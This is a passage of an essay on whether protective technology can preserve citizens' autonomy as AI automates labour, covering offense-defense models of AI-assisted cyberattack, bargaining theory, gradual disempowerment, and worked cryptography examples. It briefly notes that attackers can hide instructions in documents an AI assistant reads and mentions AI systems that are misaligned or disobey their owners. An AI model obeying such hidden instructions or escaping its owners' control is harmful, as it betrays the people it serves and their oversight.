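In the model, an attack is almost always possible when the attacker finds 99% of the flaws and the defender finds 50%. If those rates are reversed, an attack is possible 5% of the time. Who has the better AI therefore matters far more in the model than how good AI is in general. Even if the defender finds 90% of the flaws, there is a 65% chance that an attacker with the best tools can get in.

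Defenders can fall behind in several ways. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that high prices, poor infrastructure or another government's export decision could cut a country's defenders off from the best models. Access can also end after people have come to rely on it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the hopeful part of the scaling result assumes that companies invest in defense, which organizations with old systems and small budgets often fail to do. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as they arrive and wait for repair, and finds that successful attacks rise disproportionately when only attackers have AI.

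Giving everyone the same AI model, as supporters of open weights propose, would close the gap between attackers and defenders but not necessarily make people safer. Raising both sides' chance of finding each flaw from 10% to 50% increases the chance that an attack is possible from 61% to 94%. Open release helps most when the tools let defenders find almost every flaw, and nobody knows in advance when that will be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the effect of defensive AI on the balance between attack and defense as an open question, partly because a tool that detects flaws can serve both sides.

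Giving defenders the best tools first avoids the dangerous middle of the table. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it offered an advanced model to selected organizations so they could secure their software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) finds that this helped the firms that had access and left an asymmetry between countries. People without access can also benefit, because fixing a flaw in a web browser protects everyone who installs the update. But someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and a company making that decision is more likely to include a government than that government's critics.

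Defenders who lack the best tools can partly make up for it by sharing what they know. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker whose AI strengthens attacks and wears down the defenses it meets. An attacker normally gains when there are more places to attack, because the defender has to spread its effort among them. In Bono's model, this advantage disappears if everything the defender learns in one place improves detection in all the others.

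Private firms may share too few warnings about attacks for that to happen, because shared warnings are a public good that benefits firms whether or not they contribute. Each firm has a stronger reason to buy its own protection, which can divert attackers to other targets. Bono therefore conjectures that companies will overspend on their own protection and underspend on shared warnings, but he has not derived this from the model. Individuals are in an even weaker position, since a single person sees very few attacks and can learn little from them.

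### New flaws and slow repairs

Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model leaves out time. In the model, nobody adds new flaws during the search, and a defender deals with a flaw simply by finding it. In practice, developers change software constantly, and a hospital may take months to install a fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe recognize that defense can win in the long run only if defenders find flaws faster than developers introduce them.

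*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models the backlog of known flaws waiting to be fixed. For example, a company that can fix 20 flaws a month keeps up if it finds 15. If AI raises its discoveries to 60, the backlog grows by 40 a month, at least until the stock of old flaws runs down. After that, the size of the backlog depends on how many flaws new code introduces. Overloaded staff also become worse at identifying the most important flaws.

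Faghani simulated networks of 260 connected systems. In a network built around a few hubs, with AI making discovery eight times faster, doubling repair capacity lowered an overall risk score to 0.66. Weakening the connections between systems by 60% lowered it only to 0.83, and doing both lowered it to 0.62. Added repair capacity therefore reduced risk more in this simulation, although the paper's abstract says that separating systems can do more in such networks.

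Faghani chose the settings instead of measuring them in real companies, and the result depends on attackers being able to exploit a flaw soon after defenders discover it. This assumption is realistic when a company announces a flaw or when both sides use similar tools. But putting a flaw on a private repair list hardly makes it easier for outsiders to find.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) places the bottleneck elsewhere. In its numerical example, AI speeds up both attack and defense, and patching becomes so fast that finding flaws becomes the slow step. The number of successful attacks then grows without limit. If either model is roughly right, a tool that speeds up only one part of the defender's work may achieve very little.

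The advantage also depends on whether the target keeps growing. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that repeated testing will eventually close every hole in a fixed set, provided that testers always have some chance of finding each one and repairs work and last. If the set keeps growing, testers will still close any particular hole eventually, but there may never be a time when all of them are closed.

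AI assistants are a growing target of this kind. An attacker can hide instructions in any document an assistant reads, and longer conversations make new tricks possible. The personal AI assistant in Buterin's picture of 2042 may therefore be much harder to secure than the encryption that protects its messages. The race between finders does not apply to some programs. Lohn notes that even a superintelligent AI could not directly break software formally proved secure, though it could attack the hardware or another assumption behind the proof.

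### Where defenders cannot cover everything

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model, defense wins at high levels of investment if a defender can cover every route of attack and if covering a route stops nearly every attack along it. They doubt that a defender could ever cover every route a missile might take. Interceptors sometimes miss, and too many in the air would get in one another's way. If each interceptor hits 80% of the time, an average of two missiles get through when 10 interceptors meet 10 missiles, and 200 get through when 1,000 meet 1,000. Swarms of defensive drones might do better, because a drone can hover and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

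Other writers worry more about biology. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI often favors the attacker there, since an engineered virus copies itself while researchers are still looking for a cure, and many old viruses still have none. The paper recommends spreading technologies that favor defense and restricting those that make catastrophic attacks easy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that defensive acceleration is hopeless because some future technologies will be much easier to use as weapons than to defend against, a fear Bostrom also expresses with his urn metaphor.

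Nobody has shown that such technologies exist, and there are defenses against a virus besides a cure. Air filters and ultraviolet light work even on airborne germs that no laboratory has identified. However, they offer limited protection when only a few places have them, because a filter in one office does little for people who catch the virus on the train home. Trials can measure how well these devices work, but the theory suggests that a few installations will give a poor idea of what thousands would achieve.

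### Whether easy defense makes people free

Besides Switzerland, Buterin supports his view that easy defense helps free institutions survive with an idea about land and sea powers from the historian Sarah Paine, which he discusses in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, his interview with 80,000 Hours. Island nations can value trade and openness, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. He wants technology to make the world more like mountains and rivers and less like the steppe.

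The sea helped protect the liberties of people in Britain, but it did not protect people in India from the soldiers who arrived on British ships. Switzerland's record is also mixed. Until 1798 the canton of Bern ruled the French-speaking Vaud as a subject territory, and Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971.

Other countries fit the pattern badly, since safety from invasion removes only one cause of tyranny. Albania is mountainous, and its communist ruler Enver Hoxha had well over 100,000 concrete bunkers built against invasion, but he ran one of the most repressive states in Europe. Denmark is flat and fell to Germany within hours in 1940, but it is now one of the freest countries in the world.

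When attack has a very strong advantage, technology that helps defenders only somewhat could leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a strong advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they pay for large armies and still fight large wars. A very strong advantage for attack makes war likely, but shorter and cheaper.

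The history of upland Southeast Asia supports Buterin's argument better than his own examples do, because the terrain protected people from their would-be rulers. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James Scott calls the region Zomia. He argues that for many centuries people moved into the hills to escape the taxes, forced labor and conscription of the valley kingdoms. Soldiers struggled to reach the hill people, many of whom grew root crops that they could leave in the ground and an army would have had to dig up. Scott thinks the hills largely stopped being a refuge after the Second World War, when governments had roads, telephones and aircraft.

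Historians dispute how many hill people descended from runaways, and some hill groups raided others for slaves. But if Scott is broadly right, Zomia shows that protection can preserve autonomy for a very long time. Protection also worked together with labor leverage. The valley kings had plenty of land but too few people to farm it, so each family that left weakened them. A king with machines to grow his rice would have had less reason to chase runaways and no reason to offer them better terms to return.

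Castles were among the best defenses of their time, and they mostly served lords. A small garrison behind stone walls could hold off a much larger army for months. After 1066 the Normans built castles across England to control a population that greatly outnumbered them. Castles also limited kings, who might have to besiege rebellious barons one at a time. Jervis gives the destruction of the feudal barons as an example of how states centralize power when attack has the advantage. Peasants could shelter inside the walls during a raid, but only if the lord let them in.

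The main difference between the hills and the castle was cost. A poor family could take refuge in the hills, but only a rich man could build a castle. Encrypted messaging is more like the hills, because it costs almost nothing and people can use it without depending on a powerful protector. An automated air defense system is more like the castle, because few can afford to build one.

### Who counts as the defender

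Offense-defense theory usually treats a state as a single defender, so it has trouble with cases where a government uses its defenses against its own citizens. East Germany's government officially called the Berlin Wall the "Anti-Fascist Protection Rampart," though it built the wall to stop its citizens from leaving. Jervis expected changes to the status quo to be rarer when defense has the advantage. This is good for the citizens of a free country that fears invasion, but bad for people who live under a dictator and want to remove him, because the theory counts them as attackers.

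In March 1920, strikers in Germany defeated the Kapp putsch without storming a building. Against a ruler who did not need their work, they might have had to use force, and automated guards would make force much less likely to succeed. Stronger defense could then keep a bad government in power. Similarly, on a smaller scale, better computer security protects a family's photographs, but it also protects a secret police force's files from leaks and an AI company's model from theft.

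Slayton's point that a balance exists only between particular opponents helps resolve this. The secret police can also use end-to-end encryption, but ordinary people could rarely read police messages before, so they lose little and gain a good deal. A government can afford thousands of armed drones for each one a citizen can buy, so citizens may well end up weaker than if neither side had any. A germ-killing lamp in a train station protects police officers and protesters equally and gives neither any power over the other.

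## Models of bargaining: whether protection can replace the power to withhold work

Even if protective technology lets an ordinary citizen keep her messages, savings and home safe from a much stronger government, she still needs an income. If she has lost her job to AI, she may have to get that income from people who do not need her. Political economists have long studied when the powerful make concessions to everyone else, and their models help distinguish what protection can achieve from what workers achieved by striking.

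### Concessions under the threat of revolt

In the nineteenth century, the rich minorities who ran most Western countries gave the vote to poorer people, who then used it to tax the rich. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this as a way of preventing revolution. In its model, any revolution the poor attempt succeeds, leaves the rich with nothing, and destroys part of the economy. The poor can organize a revolution only in some years. In those years, the rich can either tax themselves and pay the poor, or permanently give the poor the vote.

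In an invented example, a country produces 100 a year, of which the poor majority receive 40. A revolution would leave them 60 a year. If the rich imposed the highest tax that would not drive production into untaxed work at home, the poor would receive 70. If the poor could revolt only one year in ten, the rich would pay only in that year and the poor would average 43, so they would do better to revolt at once. They would accept the vote instead, because a poor majority could then set the tax itself and receive 70 every year. If the poor could revolt nine years in ten, they would average 67, and the rich could keep power by paying. If all years count equally, payments prevent a revolution only when the poor can revolt in more than two years out of three.

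British history fits the model. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. The Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. But Acemoglu and Robinson attribute part of that fall to a growing number of skilled workers. They also accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed to the reforms.

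In this model, the poor threaten to take over the economy, whether or not anyone needs their work. Automation would give them more reason to revolt, because they would have less to lose as wages fell and more to gain as the rich came to own nearly everything. But it could also make a revolution physically impossible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a dictator with totally loyal drones and robots could suppress uprisings. The rich would then have no reason to pay anything, however angry the poor became.

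People who already have the vote may lose it. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the rich cannot take it back, on the grounds that excluding people is difficult once they have formed parties. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), however, they allow for coups, which the rich have reason to attempt because democracy redistributes. Germany's general strike of 1920 defeated such an attempt within days. If machines did the strikers' work, a coup would be much easier and the vote would be a weaker guarantee. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which builds on the same model, adds that redistribution stays at its level only because it "is held there by political work."

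### A strike before and after automation

In another invented example, citizens threaten to strike unless their ruler makes a payment that would cost him 20. Their labor produces 60, and a strike would stop half of it, so he pays to avoid losing 30. After automation, their labor produces only 4, so he refuses because a strike would now cost him only 2.

The citizens also have savings worth 20. To seize them, the ruler has to spend 5 on coercion and then face the same strike. Before automation, the total cost is 35, so he leaves the savings alone. After automation it is 7, and he takes them. If protective technology raises the cost of coercion from 5 to 25, the total is 27 and the savings are safe again.

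| Situation | Cost of a strike | Cost of coercion | Does the ruler pay 20 on demand? | Does he seize savings worth 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 30 | 5 | Yes | No |
| After automation | 2 | 5 | No | Yes |
| After automation, with protective technology | 2 | 25 | No | No |

Citizens could once protect their savings and secure the payment by threatening to strike. Protective technology can keep the savings safe, but it cannot make the ruler pay, because the ruler loses almost nothing by leaving well-protected citizens alone.

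Citizens also lose the power to win the payment long before automation is complete. A strike that stops half of labor's output costs the ruler more than 20 only while labor produces more than 40. Once labor's output has fallen by one-third, to 40, citizens can win only smaller concessions by striking. Real rulers have other reasons to concede that the example omits, such as elections or conscience, and reasons to refuse, such as the fear that one concession will invite more demands. But to win 20 by bargaining alone after that fall, citizens would need something else that the ruler could not do without.

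### Cheaper exit

People can withhold their presence or their money from a state. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, recalls that Montesquieu placed great hopes in the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants send wealth abroad without leaving a trace. Princes could no longer seize such wealth at will, and Montesquieu thought this forced them to govern more wisely. Supporters of cryptocurrency make much the same argument today.

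Hirschman was less hopeful, because by the twentieth century the rich were using capital flight to resist taxes and social reforms. A tool for hiding wealth would help a worker keep her savings, but it would also help the owner of a data center avoid the tax that might have funded an income for her.

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's ideas into a game. A government has taken a benefit worth 1 from a citizen. She can leave and get E, protest at a cost of c, or accept the loss and get 0. Leaving can mean emigrating, moving her money or working less. The government values keeping her at L. It gives the benefit back only if L is greater than 1 and E is greater than 0, that is, if it needs her and she has a credible way out.

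Suppose leaving is worth 0.3 to her and protesting lowers her payoff by 0.2. If L is 1.5, she protests, the government backs down, and she ends up with 0.8. If automation reduces L to 0.4, the government keeps what it took even if she leaves. Protest is then pointless, so she leaves and gets 0.3 instead of the nothing she would get if she had no way out. Easier exit therefore improves her position, but it does not make the government need her.

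Governments that needed their people have responded to emigration in opposite ways. Hirschman describes how Ireland lost about 15 people per thousand each year in the late 1950s and adopted an economic plan to give people reasons to stay. East Germany instead built the Berlin Wall. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, East Germans could leave again, and protests grew until their government opened the Wall. Clark and colleagues conclude that the regime had always depended on its citizens, although it looked secure while they were trapped.

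A government that did not need workers might be glad to see unhappy people go. Hirschman cites a study of Italy before the First World War in which higher emigration was associated with fewer socialist votes, so exit can weaken those who stay behind.

Emigrants also need somewhere to go. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families could leave a chief who demanded too much or failed to find food, because the land was thinly populated and they could feed themselves elsewhere. Today nearly all usable land has an owner. Countries that once admitted migrants for their labor may not want them when they don't need that labor. Switching between online services is much easier than emigrating, and it can put pressure on a company as long as the company wants customers and they have money.

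### Secure coordination

Encrypted messaging could make it easier to organize a strike, boycott or revolt. Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, attributes changes in the threat of revolution to changes in citizens' ability to act together. If secure tools let people organize in almost any year instead of one in ten, the rich in the first example would have to pay almost every year, even if they never shared power. Acemoglu and Robinson think a frequent threat of revolution may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of its time, introduced a welfare state.

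However, coordination can only multiply the effect of withholding work. Suppose it lets citizens in the strike example stop all work instead of half. This raises the loss from a strike from 30 to 60 before automation, but only from 2 to 4 after it, which is still far below 20. Clark and colleagues assume that citizens can already act together, and in their game a government that does not need citizens still ignores them.

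Well-organized people without valuable work could still vote as a bloc, boycott a company or block the road to a data center. But a boycott needs customers with money, and a blockade needs police who cannot or will not clear the road. The government could also shut down the network, and cameras would show who came to the blockade even if the messages used to organize it stayed private.

### Restraints on automated force

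If automated police and soldiers were hard to use against the public, mass resistance would remain possible even when nobody needed human labor. Elites would then still face the threat that leads them to make concessions in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Restraints on automated force could therefore protect citizens and restore their bargaining power.

Engineers could design military AI to refuse clearly illegal orders. They could also adapt Buterin's soft pause to require fresh cryptographic signatures from the executive, the legislature and a court before armed robots could operate inside the country. Inspectors would have to confirm that every robot they were shown had the mechanism and that the government had no hidden ones.

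A ruler who controlled the factories might still replace the chips or secretly build a second force. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries to push governments toward rapid military automation, and generals would resist any mechanism that an enemy might use to switch off their weapons. A legislature would have the best chance of imposing such restraints while the ruler still depended on human soldiers.

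*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more hopeful and predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It argues that machines have no real loyalty to a party or nation and may develop in ways their owners cannot control, while automation leaves many citizens redundant and discontented. But a machine that disobeys a ruler won't necessarily help the public, and the ruler can ignore discontent if people cannot act on it.

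Weapons have sometimes shifted power toward ordinary people. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine give the example of the change from bronze to iron. Bronze was so scarce that a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and inequality fell as massed infantry replaced the elite. Cheap drones resemble iron weapons in being easy to obtain, but a government can buy autonomous drones without recruiting anyone, whereas a king still had to recruit an army to carry iron spears.

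### Ownership of productive machines

Citizens could also own the machines that replace their labor. Suppose that in the strike example they own AI systems and robots that produce 60. If they can shut down half of that production, a refusal again costs the ruler 30, so he pays. They would also need the payment less, because the machines would earn them a living.

Drago and Laine hope for an economy in which each person directs AI agents that share her judgment and use her local knowledge. The agents' earnings would be hers, and the state would tax her instead of the agents, so it would again depend on citizens for revenue. To bring this about, Drago and Laine want cheap open models and eventually a powerful processor in every home. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

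Owning machines provides an income, but it gives people little bargaining power unless the machines are hard to replace. A striking nurse has leverage partly because it takes years to train another. If a thousand households switch off their AI agents, the government may be able to rent identical ones from a large company the same afternoon. Private data or knowledge of a local trade could make a household's agents harder to replace.

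Ownership also has physical requirements that software cannot remove. A handful of factories make the most advanced chips, machines need electricity, and robots and solar panels need land. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, which might make even necessities unaffordable. Owners are also vulnerable to physical force, since encryption can protect the data on a home server but cannot stop police from seizing the server.

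Price may be an obstacle too, at least for a time. Drago and Laine worry about AI that does a skilled job for about $20,000 a year. At that price, an employer could afford to replace a worker with AI, but few workers could afford to buy it.

### The argument over gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that any single remedy will be enough. In their account, ordinary competition can end the dependence on human work that has made economies and states serve people. A company that keeps humans in charge loses business to one that lets AI make the decisions, because AI is faster, and a country that limits AI falls behind its rivals. People and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to make useless, which speeds up the replacement of human workers. Companies that profit can spend the money on lobbying and persuasion, so people lose influence over politics and culture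 as well as the economy.

Protective technology is a weak answer to this problem because people would suffer largely from neglect, and a government can stop funding schools and clinics without reading anyone's messages. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. But the more a restriction costs, the more companies gain by evading it, so they regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

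Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, that when wages disappear the income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. He expects a small number of people to end up with power. He sees little reason why the leaders of governments and AI companies would also lose control, unless the AI systems were misaligned, that is, did not reliably pursue what people wanted.

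This is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity will lose power, but as Davidson recognizes, it gives little reassurance to citizens without capital. Even people who live on investments would be more exposed than they are now, because if they lost their savings, they could not earn more by working.

Davidson also thinks a gradual process would give people time to understand the problem and respond, with help from powerful AI. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* describes a similar response from alignment researchers, who expect that future aligned AIs will either solve the problem or be unable to save anyone. The essay mentions the retort that people would then be keeping control by doing exactly what the AIs told them, but calls it rather unhelpful. Waiting would still leave citizens with less leverage to demand a response.

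In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks the scenario leaves out people fighting back. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the loss of influence worse but none that slows it. Jedlička points out that expectations alone can change events, as when depositors who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. People who expect AI to take their jobs may likewise organize before it does. The strike example suggests they would have the best chance of winning then.

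Drago and Laine's answer depends on such timing, because they want ownership of AI to spread widely before labor loses its value. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that governments should tax AI by the token (the small unit of text that models process) before they lose the incentive to do so. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares how proposals would affect incomes and inequality as automation advances, which is a separate question from whether any government would adopt them.

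Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests why citizens may do better to demand ownership than money. The rich can stop an annual payment once the threat behind it has passed, whereas the vote gave poor people a lasting share of power. Citizens who can still strike might use that leverage to win machines or shares of their own. In the strike example, they would have to do so before the output of their labor fell to 40. Protective technology could then help them keep what they had won by making it harder to take back.

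Citizens might lose what they own even without confiscation. Drago and Laine cite Russia's rapid economic transition in the 1990s, which left a few oligarchs in control of much of the economy. The government had given citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply because they needed cash. People who had just lost their wages to AI would be under the same pressure to sell.

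## What cryptography can prove, and the assumptions beneath it

Citizens can keep the autonomy they have won only if their protection holds against opponents with far more money. Cryptography is the most promising tool for this. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a system requires solving a particular mathematical problem, whereas a lock maker can only report that nobody has picked the lock yet. The proof helps only if the problem is hard to solve, and in 2026 AI began to find weaknesses in problems that experts had trusted.

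### Agreeing on a secret in public

Two people who have never met can agree on a secret key even if someone records everything they send each other. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to do this in 1976. Their method repeatedly divides by a fixed number and keeps only the remainder. If that number is 23, for example, 30 becomes 7.

Suppose Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. Alice picks the secret number 6, raises 5 to the sixth power and gets 15,625. She divides by 23 and sends Bob only the remainder, 8. Bob picks the secret number 15, does the same calculation and sends her 19. Alice then raises Bob's 19 to the power of 6, and Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power of 15. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 2, because each has in effect raised 5 to the power of 6 × 15. They now share the key 2 without either having sent it.

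An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19. The obvious way to get the key is to find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. With numbers this small, she can try every power in a minute. Real systems use a prime number with more than 600 digits, or an elliptic curve, where points on a curve replace the remainders and much shorter numbers give similar protection. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps, which would take a machine doing a trillion steps a second about ten billion billion years.

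Alice can't tell from the exchange who is at the other end. Someone who controls the network could agree on one key with her and another with Bob, then read every message while passing it on. Messaging apps therefore let two users compare short codes, which won't match if someone has intercepted the exchange. Users who never compare codes are trusting the company that distributes the keys.

End-to-end encrypted apps run exchanges like this between phones and keep replacing the keys as a conversation goes on. The provider therefore has little to give a government, which could otherwise get the readable messages of a million people with one request. When a US grand jury subpoenaed the developer of the messaging app Signal in 2016, the developer could supply only the date an account was created and the date it last connected.

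A government that wants the messages themselves must then get into people's phones, which takes work for each target. Some of that work can be reused, because a spyware company that finds a flaw in a popular model can use it against thousands of people. But each use gives the phone's maker another chance to notice and fix the flaw. Backups can be easier to get. If Alice's phone saves her chats to a company's servers without end-to-end encryption, the government can again get them with one request to the company.

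### Proving a fact without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. One of the simplest, which Claus Schnorr published in 1989, lets Alice prove that she knows a secret number. The public numbers are 23 and 2. The powers of 2 leave only 11 different remainders when divided by 23, and then repeat. Alice's secret is 7, and her public value is 13, the remainder of 2^7. She proves to a website that she knows the secret in four steps:

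1. Alice picks a random number, 5, and sends the remainder of 2^5, which is 9. This is her commitment.
2. The website sends a random challenge, 3.
3. Alice calculates 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. Because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, she subtracts 22 and sends 4.
4. The website calculates 2^4 = 16. It also calculates 9 × 13^3 = 19,773, which leaves a remainder of 16. The two sides match, so it accepts the proof.

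Someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare an answer to one challenge by guessing the challenge in advance, but can't prepare answers to two. If Alice also answered the challenge 8 with the same commitment, her response would be 6. The two challenges differ by 5 and the two responses by 2, so five times her secret must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 11, which means the secret is 7. Anyone able to answer two challenges could therefore calculate the secret. An impostor has one chance in 11 here, and in real systems usually less than one in 2^100.

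The website learns nothing from the conversation about the secret that only Alice knows, because anyone could have written the whole conversation without her. They could choose the challenge 3 and the response 4 first, then work backwards to the commitment 9.

Programmers can extend the idea to almost any claim a computer can check. They turn the claim into equations, and the person making the claim proves that she knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Suppose a government gives Alice a digital identity card with its signature on her name, birth date and nationality. Her phone can prove that she holds a card with a valid signature and a birth date at least 18 years ago. A shop then learns that she is an adult, but not her name or exact age.

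Citizenship can be proved in the same way. For Alice to sign a petition open only to citizens, her phone would prove that her card names the right country and attach a code calculated from her secret and the petition's title. If she signed twice, the same code would appear twice, but nobody could trace it to her or link it to her signature on another petition. Union members could similarly show an employer that 400 of them support a strike without revealing their names. The employer would still take the number seriously only if it needed those 400 workers.

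The proof does not limit the power of whoever issues the card. A government that refuses Alice a card, or cancels hers, shuts her out of everything that requires one. In a 2025 essay on digital identity, Buterin warned that if each person can have only one account, a government or employer can make Alice reveal her secret and then see everything she has done with it.

### Using a distant AI without trusting its owner

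End-to-end encryption works well for messages because the company only has to deliver them. It is harder to apply to a chatbot in a data center, which normally has to read a question to answer it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data that stays encrypted.

A toy version can add two numbers. Alice wants a server to add 20 and 30 without learning either, and all the arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. She adds a secret number to each, 57 to the first and 81 to the second, and sends the results, 77 and 11. The server adds them and returns 88. Alice subtracts her two secrets, which together come to 38, and gets 50. The server has done the addition but seen only numbers that look random.

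Running a language model also takes many billions of multiplications. In 2009, Craig Gentry described the first method that could handle any number of additions and multiplications. Schemes of this kind hide each number under a small random error, which grows with every operation. The server has to run a slow procedure to shrink the errors before they spoil the answer. It also has to replace some of the model's steps with approximations built from addition and multiplication.

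Computing on encrypted data is very slow. In *THOR* (2024), Moon, Yoo and colleagues took about 10 minutes to run BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on 128 tokens of encrypted text using one graphics processor. Without encryption this takes a few thousandths of a second, so encryption made it roughly 100,000 times slower.

Homomorphic encryption hides Alice's question but does not show that the company ran the model she paid for. To check that, she needs verifiable computation, which lets her verify a result without repeating the work. The company publishes a short fingerprint of its model and attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, showing that the model with that fingerprint produced it. Alice can check the proof without seeing the model's parameters, though the company can still read her question.

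Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. An ordinary pass takes about a second or less, so proving it took at least several hundred times as long, and probably more than a thousand. Checking the proof took seconds.

An answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take almost three hours at a slowdown of 1,000 times, and more than 11 days at 100,000 times. Both measurements are two years old, and faster methods have probably appeared since. But a hundredfold improvement on the 100,000-times slowdown would still leave encrypted computation about 1,000 times slower than normal, which is too slow for conversation.

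Proofs can become affordable sooner, because a company could commit to all its answers and then prove only one in 1,000, chosen at random. If proofs slow computation 1,000-fold, this would roughly double its computing costs. If the company secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of answers, 300 such checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it. Similar sampling doesn't work for privacy, because a company that can read 999 of every 1,000 questions sees nearly everything its users ask. People who want private AI today therefore have to run a model on their own machine or trust a secure enclave, a part of a processor built to hide data from the machine's owner.

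### What the proofs do not cover

Encryption protects a message as it travels between devices, but the receiving device has to decrypt it before anyone can read it. Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, runs on the target's phone and can copy messages after the phone has decrypted them.

Messages also leave metadata, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. If 30 employees contact the same labor lawyer the night before a walkout, an employer with access to the phone records can guess the subject. A service can collect less of this information, and networks such as Tor send traffic through several relays to hide who is talking to whom. However, someone who watches both ends of the connection can often match the traffic by its timing.

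Anyone who holds the only key to something valuable can be threatened for it. Alice can protect her savings by splitting the key into five shares, any three of which can recover the key, and giving them to friends in different countries. Threatening her alone would then fail. Splitting the key does little to protect messages she reads every day, because her phone has to be able to open them.

Programmers can also make mistakes when they turn sound mathematics into software. In Schnorr's proof, Alice needs a new random number each time, because two answers that use the same number reveal her secret. Sony reused a number in a related method for signing PlayStation 3 software, and in 2010 hackers calculated the company's secret key with much the same subtraction as in the example above. Formal verification can rule out many such errors, but only in the code it covers.

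### Problems that experts believe are hard

Even perfect software on a safe phone depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems, such as finding discrete logarithms, are hard to solve. Someone who could find discrete logarithms quickly would get Alice's secret 6 from the 8 she sent Bob, and her secret 7 from her public value 13. He could then read her messages and pretend to be her. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers rely on them because many capable people have looked for a fast way to solve them and failed.

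RSA, the first practical public-key method, dates from 1978 and probably depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of large numbers. Mathematicians have studied that problem for about 350 years, according to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin. In 2005 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government systems and also intercepts foreign communications, urged people to switch to the newer elliptic-curve methods. In 2015 it told those who had not yet switched to wait for something better.

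In 1994 Peter Shor found a method by which a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers and solve discrete logarithms, which would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. No such machine exists yet, but to prepare for one, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran an open process to choose replacements and published the first standards in 2024. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

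Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy on graph paper but seems extremely hard in so many dimensions. The standards use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern makes keys smaller and calculations faster but might also help an attacker.

Now that AI can also search for attacks, decades of failed human attempts to break a scheme are weaker evidence that it is secure. HAWK, a signature scheme under evaluation at NIST, had survived two years of expert review when, in July 2026, an Anthropic model working largely alone for about 60 hours found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that this cut the work needed to break the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The discovery cost about $100,000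 in computing. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme. Anthropic published a second result at the same time, which *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes as an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data once two parties share a key.

On November 30 Anthropic published an attack on the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Outside cryptographers who had seen the work two weeks earlier concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need a quantum computer and, against the real standards, vastly more computation than older attacks. Breaking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 operations.

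The attack is still important because the number of steps it takes grows slowly as the lattices get larger. As an invented example, suppose an old attack takes 2^n steps for a problem of size n, and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). At size 256, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^1280, so the new one is useless. At size 65,536, the old attack takes 2^65,536 steps and the new one takes only 2^5120. If someone reduced the 20 to 2, the new attack would take 2^128 steps at size 256, making it much better than the old one at that size as well.

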